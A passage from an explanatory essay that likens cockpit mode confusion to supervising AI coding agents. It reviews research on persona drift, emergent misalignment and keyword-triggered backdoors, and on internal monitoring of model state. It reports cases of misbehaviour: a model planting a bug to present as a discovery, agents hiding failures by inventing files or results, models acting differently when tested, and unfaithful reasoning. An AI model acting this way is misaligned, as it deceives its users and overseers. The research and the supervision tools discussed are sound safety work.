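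If a model behaves differently in tests, published test results may describe behavior that users seldom see in their own work, much as practicing high-speed aborts taught pilots little about low-speed ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document about an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

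### Drift over a conversation

Companies train their models to play the part of a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a project that included researchers from Anthropic, measured how firmly three open models keep to that part: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, from an editor to a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Averaging over many answers gave one vector, or list of numbers, for each character. The Assistant Axis is a difference between two averages:

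*a* = average for the normal assistant − average for the other characters

The projection of a model's current activations onto *a* then shows how close the model is to its normal part.

Next, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding or writing. They moved well away from it when the simulated user talked about emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. This happened with all three simulated users.

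The trigger is fairly clear, but the shift may not persist by itself. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position along the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. A model that drifts during a long talk about loneliness may just be responding to one emotional message after another. If so, it should move back toward the assistant end of the axis when the user asks for a spreadsheet formula. A cockpit mode, by contrast, stays engaged until some event ends it.

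To see whether position affects behavior, the researchers told a model to play a character, asked it something harmless and then made a harmful request. The farther the first answer lay from the assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation (the correlation squared). The character also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two characters are about equally far from the assistant.

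In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues stopped the projection from falling below a minimum *τ*. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

With a minimum of 5 and a projection of 3, the bracket gives −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is above 5, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, the rule reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts designed to draw the model out of its role, without lowering benchmark scores. Users would not be notified of the limit unless someone added a display.

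Earlier work had found drift in other settings. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. That experiment supports the existence of drift, but not this way of measuring it.

The results are mildly reassuring for people who use coding agents, because coding kept the models close to their normal role. But fifteen turns is short compared with an agent's working session. The developer whose agents began doing unrequested things after half an hour may also have seen a different problem, such as earlier instructions dropping out of the context.

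### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, the effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

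Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect at OpenAI by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

The researchers then looked for components of the model's activations that had grown stronger. One of them, which they named the "toxic persona," is most active in passages where morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The researchers propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along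 with that character's other habits.

Later work mostly supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that four unrelated subjects shared one small group of components, which was already present before fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned caused misalignment, which rose as more was added, up to 45.4 percent.

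Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the components to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions bring out misalignment more than others, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict which.

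For a user, this would be closer to the provider replacing the model than to a change of mode. Nothing in a session switches it on or off, and it lasts until somebody retrains the model. In OpenAI's experiments, retraining on a few hundred correct examples was enough to end it.

Some fine-tuned models fit the criteria much better because their misalignment depends on context. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues trained models that misbehave only when certain keywords or contexts are present. After further training on harmless examples, such models looked normal in general tests but still misbehaved on prompts resembling the original training.

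Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar case, from work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, that is more worrying for users of agents. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became broadly misaligned. Safety training then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misalignment persisted when it worked as a coding agent. The kind of task acts much like a mode setting, and someone who tried the model in a chat would form the wrong expectation. Researchers deliberately trained these models to go wrong, so the cases show that such a state can exist but not that it is common in products.

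### Reading the state from inside the model

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. The method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, instructs a model to display a trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another, then subtracts the averages:

*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this to 53 traits. A developer can monitor a trait by projecting new activations onto its vector. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then expressed the corresponding trait.

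Such readings can also give early warning of misalignment. In experiments by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, the toxic-persona component became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Across the models they examined, it distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones without error. But these results come from comparing whole models before and after training. A supervisor wants to predict what one model will do next, which is harder.

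Gurnee and colleagues read the state of a model from moment to moment. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and their method asks how a small change in one layer's activations *h*ₗ would affect the final layer, from which the model's next word comes:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

The average covers the current and later positions in a thousand sample texts. Multiplying the current activations by *J*ₗ and converting the result into vocabulary gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. Because the average covers many contexts, the list can include words that never appear in the answer.

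In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's core, so it added one to the code and set out to present it as a discovery. As the model wrote that it would add the bug, the word "fake" ranked high in a reading of its internal state, before its text mentioned deception. That reading would have been very useful to a supervisor.

It is harder to say how often such readings are right. To measure test awareness, the researchers scored how strongly the words "fictional" and "simulation" appeared compared with a hundred unrelated words. They compared this score with a second internal method, which describes activations in ordinary language. When they paired a position that the second method had flagged as test-aware with one that it had not, the flagged position scored higher 85 percent of the time. The two internal readings agree fairly well, but neither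 is a record of what the model did.

An alarm based on the score would also go off far too often. The second method flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. Suppose the scores of flagged and unflagged positions both follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80 percent of the flagged positions would then also pick out about 26 percent of the rest:

0.80 × 198 ≈ 158 correct alarms

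0.26 × 93,800 ≈ 24,400 false alarms

That is more than 150 false alarms for each correct one. The researchers offer the score only as a proof of concept and expect better ones are possible.

Real use and tests overlap on this measure too. Of 16 sets of tests, 12 scored higher on average than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and 10 scored higher than its internal chats. The words can also be ambiguous. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "fictional" often ranked high when the model was playing a character or had drifted from its normal role, so the word may not indicate a suspected test.

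Heidari and colleagues tried a simpler method, which did worse. They used 16 pairs of prompts to derive a direction for test awareness in six open models. At the best layer, the direction distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages in more than 70 percent of random pairs. But it barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. In four of the six models, a random direction correlated at least as well with those mentions.

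Gurnee and colleagues do not claim their method is sufficient for monitoring. Well-practiced behavior may not involve the activity the method reads, and the method can miss ideas that have no single-word name. The user of a commercial agent also cannot access the model's activations, so the provider would have to compute the reading and choose to show it.

### How far the word "mode" fits

Calling these shifts modes is useful because it leads researchers to repeat the same request in a chat and in a coding task, or with and without signs that the model is being tested, and compare the results. Models may also have real internal boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Janiak and colleagues, who gradually changed a model's input and found that activations in the middle layers stayed stable over a range and then shifted sharply.

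Much of the other evidence shows behavior changing by degrees. *PERSONA* (2026) found that traits grew steadily stronger as researchers added more of the corresponding vector, although some traits that conflicted with safety training hardly appeared even at high strengths. Modes can still depend on a continuous quantity, as when the 737-300's autothrottle changes mode at a definite airspeed. But if a display divided the Assistant Axis at some value, it would label models just above and just below that value differently even though they would behave almost identically.

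A model's states can also combine, whereas the MD-88 autopilot, as Rushby describes it, has one vertical mode at a time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found ten components that influenced misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. Different training data activated different mixtures of these components, and none of the fine-tuned models behaved as one would predict from any single component. A display could list all ten, but a user would have to work out what each mixture meant.

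The word "mode" therefore fits best where context changes behavior a lot, as with the model that was safe in chat and misaligned as a coding agent. It fits drift least well, because drift is gradual and may not outlast the messages that cause it.

Even an accurate reading of a model's character would miss most of what goes wrong with coding agents. Lu and colleagues found that models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers, so a light that meant "normal assistant" would be somewhat informative. But coding keeps models near that end. An agent that misunderstands "clean up old branches" and deletes the wrong ones may still be behaving exactly like a helpful assistant, so the light would probably stay on.

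## Which cockpit remedies work for agents

A reading of the model's character would not have warned anyone about the wrong branches, so an agent's supervisor needs other help. In 1993 Sarter and Woods listed several remedies for pilots: simpler modes, clearer signals, displays of past and future behavior, functions that block a mistaken action, and training. These were mostly proposals, and the two wrote that researchers had barely begun the work needed to give designers practical advice.

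The right remedy depends on the cause of the surprise. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, separates surprises caused by an inadequate mental model from those caused by inadequate information about what the automation is doing. Teaching helps a pilot who wrongly thinks a second press of the approach button cancels approach mode, but one who knows the rule and missed a change on the annunciator needs a better signal. Agents add another cause, because a learned model can behave unexpectedly even when the user fully understands the harness and has read everything on the screen.

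### Fewer and simpler modes

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a Boeing design that covers everything from taxiing to landing with seven modes, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner. Its labels describe the flight path, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN," so that pilots don't have to memorize rules for each mode.

The count of seven is weak evidence of how pilots would perform with the design. But Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, reports that a few redesigned interfaces removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Even so, manufacturers changed little on their newest aircraft, and Mumaw blames the cost. Airlines want the same pilots to fly old and new versions of an aircraft, and a new interface means more training and a greater risk of certification problems.

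Makers of agents don't have these excuses. Anthropic could replace the confusing label "don't ask on" with "refuse unapproved actions on" in its next update. However, Sarter and Woods warned that customers with different needs push designers to add modes. Makers of coding tools face the same pressure, because a programmer at a keyboard and a job that runs overnight need different permissions.

Cutting the number of labels can also leave the harness just as complex. The single label "Auto mode on" already covers a classifier that may change, "allow" rules that the harness has suspended, and boundaries the user typed into the conversation. To make the harness easier to supervise, its makers would have to reduce the number of situations in which it treats the same command differently.

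The learned model has no list of modes to shorten, but a user can limit what it can affect. An agent without access to the shared server cannot delete branches there, even though the model is as hard to predict as before.

### Signals that are hard to miss

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration advises that the display draw extra attention to an armed mode when it takes over, for example with a box that flashes for ten seconds. Boeing's displays put a box around new modes, and pilots still miss many of the changes. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change as it normally would, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended flight path.

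Pilots' eyes are often busy, so Sarter and Woods suggested using sound or touch. The FAA guidance recommends sound in some cases, such as when the autopilot is close to its limits and may soon disconnect, which specialists call "bark before bite."

An alert can expose an unintended mode change by monitoring its effect. In 2007 the captain of a DC-9 reported that his first officer had cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet and accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. The air was slightly turbulent, and neither pilot noticed at first. At 34,250 feet the altitude alerter went off, and the first officer took the aircraft back down. The alerter monitors altitude, so it works whatever has caused the climb.

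This kind of alert suits agents because it doesn't require a list of the model's modes. A harness could alert the user when an agent deletes far more files than the task seems to require, whether the cause is a lost instruction, a misunderstanding or a change of model.

People also have to understand an alert and act on it. Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* reviewed 46 accidents from 1998 to 2014. In the vast majority, either no alert warned of the hazard or the alert did not help the crew enough. Mumaw sorted the failures into five phases: detection, understanding, choosing an action, setting priorities and carrying the action out. The review shows that many things can go wrong after a crew notices an alert. It can't show how often alerts work, because a sample of accidents leaves out the flights that alerts saved.

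Programmers have similar trouble. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code anyway, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. If the two figures are comparable, the warnings still helped considerably.

### Describing the mode by its effects

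Sarter and Woods also proposed "history" displays, which would show what the crew had entered, what the automation had done, and what it would do next under its current settings. They noted that such a display would need some intelligence, because the automation's future behavior depends on events that have not happened yet.

Mumaw's interpreter display is a more recent version of the forward-looking part. It is an additional screen with a simple graphic of what the autoflight system is doing now and will do next. Airlines could fit it to existing aircraft without the cost of replacing the main interface. On this display, the pilots in the 747 study who looked at VNAV ALT and changed nothing could have seen that the aircraft would stay level past the point where they expected it to descend, without having to remember what the label implied.

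Mumaw's article covers the design principles and initial evaluation. For now, the best evidence for the display is indirect and comes from the earlier redesigns.

A harness could do the same for permission modes. If switching from auto mode to Manual would bring an old allow rule back into effect, the screen could show the message "Python commands will now run without review." The harness has the rule and the new setting, so it can work this out without a language model.

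The display could not predict the learned model's next action this way. It could show the agent's plan, but the agent may not follow it. It could also show how often similar tasks have gone wrong. That would help supervisors decide how closely to check the work, but it would not identify the mistake.

### A record of what the agent did

The backward-looking part of a history display is easier to build for an agent, because the harness can save every command and its result. But the important decision is hard to find in a very long record. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with an "Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph".

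Ordinary software first divides the record into pieces of evidence and labels each with its source. It then groups the pieces into behaviors. In an agent's session, a behavior consists of a demand, the agent's action and its response. The software groups related behaviors by task, links the groups, and marks the latest task as current and the others as history. No language model takes part until the monitor, a language model separate from the agent, reads the organized record and picks out decisions that the user should check.

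In one test, the researchers took 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. They cut off each record before the objection and asked eight language models to find the decision that led to the objection. Each model tried once with the original record and once with the organized one.

Averaged over the eight models, the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 56.4 percent of sessions, up from 50.5 percent. Two other language models scored how correctly the monitor described the decision, and that score rose from 0.42 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method helped more with long records. In the longest third, three of the monitors found correct evidence in an average of 42 percent of sessions when they read the original record and 53 percent when they read the organized one.

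These gains are modest, and the figures count only correct findings, not false alarms. The sessions also include only decisions that a user had noticed and disliked. To avoid this limit in another test, the researchers planted 500 changes in software projects so that each project contradicted its own documentation but still passed its existing tests. One change, for example, replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser one. With the organized record, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for finding the changed lines rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining what was wrong with them stayed at 0.60.

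Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of an online service passed because the program reused saved responses and never contacted the service. Codex mentioned this only when the method was added. These five cases were chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't show how reliable it is.

Language models did the searching in all these tests, so the results show that the record can help a machine find errors, which is useful if the machine then alerts a person. They don't show whether people who receive these findings make better decisions. That is worth testing, because developers have accepted sabotaged code despite warnings.

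### Keeping track of several agents

Long and colleagues tested their system, ParallelPilot, with people. It runs alongside a developer's usual coding agents. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other and which would change the same file. A dashboard has a card for each task that shows whether the agent is running, has finished or needs attention. If an agent asks a question, its card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question. The developer can open that agent's terminal with one click or read a summary of its session.

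Sixteen developers each worked on two small applications for up to 20 minutes, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub Copilot. Each application came with six tickets, or requested changes. The researchers varied the order and which application went with which tools.

| Average result | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
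| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "Had a clear picture of overall progress" (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| "Felt in control" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| "Trusted the output" (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

Only the first five differences were statistically significant. ParallelPilot made developers faster, and they reported being more aware of which agent needed them. It did not clearly increase their confidence in the output or their control over it, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a small effect.

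The experiment did not measure whether participants caught more errors. The researchers checked that completed tickets corresponded to real changes in the code, but did not require participants to review the code. When asked which set-up made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

Some participants thought they had lost knowledge by using the dashboard. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, which refreshed their memory. With it, one spoke of "giving up my internal representation," and another said, "I feel like I'm getting dumber." Bainbridge's operators had the same problem when automation ran the plant. These remarks followed an 80-minute session, so they don't show lasting harm, but they suggest that a good overview can leave a supervisor less prepared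 to step in.

It is also unclear which part of ParallelPilot helped. Participants watched a five-minute video about supervising parallel agents before using it, and six of the eight who used it first said they applied what they had learned when they later used Copilot alone. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from instruction. If so, what they learned would also have improved their Copilot results and made the measured difference smaller.

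### Blocking an action until the problem is resolved

A forcing function stops a person from continuing until they have corrected a problem. Clayton Lewis and Donald Norman described several kinds in 1986. A system can prevent the user from entering a request it can't carry out, do nothing when it receives one, or try to find out what the user meant.

Sarter and Woods had doubts about using forcing functions in the cockpit. If a pilot selects a lower altitude, that may be a mistake or the right response to a new instruction from the controller. A computer that cannot tell the difference would have to question almost everything the pilot does, often at the worst time. Forcing functions work only if each intention has a single correct action or the computer can infer the pilot's intention.

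Language models weaken this objection because they are much better at inferring intentions and can ask about them in plain language. The objection still partly applies, because Claude Code's classifier sometimes infers consent that the user never gave.

Software can block an agent more reliably when the forbidden action is clearly defined, as in the test by Hossain and colleagues. Engineers can also prove that some of a harness's blocks always hold.

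Other forcing functions act on the user. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval. These steps could make people think, but they take time, and the same researchers cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Users often approve commands in advance to avoid ordinary prompts, so they would probably try to avoid these steps too.

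A forcing function can be very small. For example, Claude Code could ignore Shift+Tab for the first second after a plan's approval prompt opens. This would protect a user who pressed the keys to leave plan mode just as the prompt appeared. Because nobody can read a plan in a second, the harness wouldn't need to infer the user's intention.

### Practice in realistic situations

Sarter and Woods wanted pilots to train by using what they knew about the automation in realistic situations, especially difficult ones that seldom occur, rather than by learning a longer list of facts. Well-built automation handles routine flights without trouble, so ordinary work gives pilots few chances to keep this knowledge fresh.

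Three pilots in the simulator study remembered the autothrottle rule only when prompted, which supports this diagnosis. But the study did not compare training methods, so it does not show that practice would have solved the problem.

A company could easily create such practice for a harness by giving programmers a copy of a project and letting them experience a fallback from auto mode, a lost instruction and a plan that opens for approval at an awkward moment. These events follow written rules, so an instructor can produce them on demand and explain them afterward.

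Practice with the model is more like training an inspector. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers who miss some could take a break, change tasks or train again. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so they can still judge it. The planted errors would give reviewers quick feedback, which ordinary work often doesn't. But a company can't plant kinds of error nobody has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employees may also fear their employer will use missed errors against them in performance reviews.

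In the writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues, an explanation of how the model works did not help people catch errors, so such explanations may be a poor substitute for practice.

### Asking the agent

Pilots could ask only each other Wiener's questions, but an agent's user can ask the agent itself "What are you doing, and why?" and get a fluent answer within seconds. That answer may be right or wrong, depending on what the user asked about.

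A model answers a question about its own actions as it answers any other, by continuing the text in its context. That text usually includes the commands it issued and their results, so the model can often say correctly what it did. The text does not include the calculation that made one command more likely than another. The model can still produce a reason that fits the events, much as an outsider could after reading the same text. *Strangers to Themselves* also suggests that models have little private insight to add.

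The context may also be incomplete, especially after compaction. The model may have no information about the permission mode or which classifier reviewed its commands, unless the harness includes this in the context. Asking an agent whether a code freeze is in force is therefore risky.

Agents sometimes give false reports that make their work look better. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not finish a task hid the failure from the user by presenting unsupported results, replacing sources they could not reach, or inventing files.

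Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence of why a model acted than an explanation given afterward, because it is in the context when the model chooses its action and can influence the choice. But it can leave out something that affected the choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

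Both models are old now, but the problem persists. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Such reasoning gives a supervisor less useful information, even if it isn't deceptive.

Asking an agent about its actions is still worthwhile if the user can check the answer. "Which command deleted the branch?" is a better question than "Why did you delete it?", because the user can check only the first answer against the harness's log. Mitchell and colleagues recommend routinely comparing agents' summaries with the log. They also describe a simple test, which is to ask an agent to summarize a deliberately deleted file and see whether it admits that it can't.

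### Remedies by layer

In the table, "tested" means somebody has measured the remedy with agents or language models, whether or not it worked well. "Untested" means the remedy is plausible but nobody has measured it with either.

| Remedy | Harness | Provider's service | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, simpler modes | Untested | Untested: fewer configurations, each with a visible name | Unavailable: no list of modes to shorten |
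| Clearer signals of change | Tested: ParallelPilot's cards improved self-rated awareness | Untested: a notice when the model or classifier changes | Untested: alerts based on the effects of actions |
| Record of past behavior | Tested: organized records helped language models find evidence; benefit to people unmeasured | Untested: the provider would have to share its records | Unavailable: the log shows actions, not their causes |
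| Display of what happens next | Untested: the harness can calculate it from its rules | Untested: advance notice of planned changes only | Untested: past failure rates, not definite predictions |
| Forcing functions | Tested: blocking reduced forbidden actions | Untested: no change of model during a session without the user's agreement | Unavailable: an instruction cannot guarantee compliance |
| Practice in context | Untested | Unavailable for changes the provider has not announced | Untested: exercises with planted errors |
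| Asking in plain language | Untested: reliable only if the answer comes from the actual settings | Untested: the provider would have to supply the facts | Tested: explanations and written reasoning are often incomplete |
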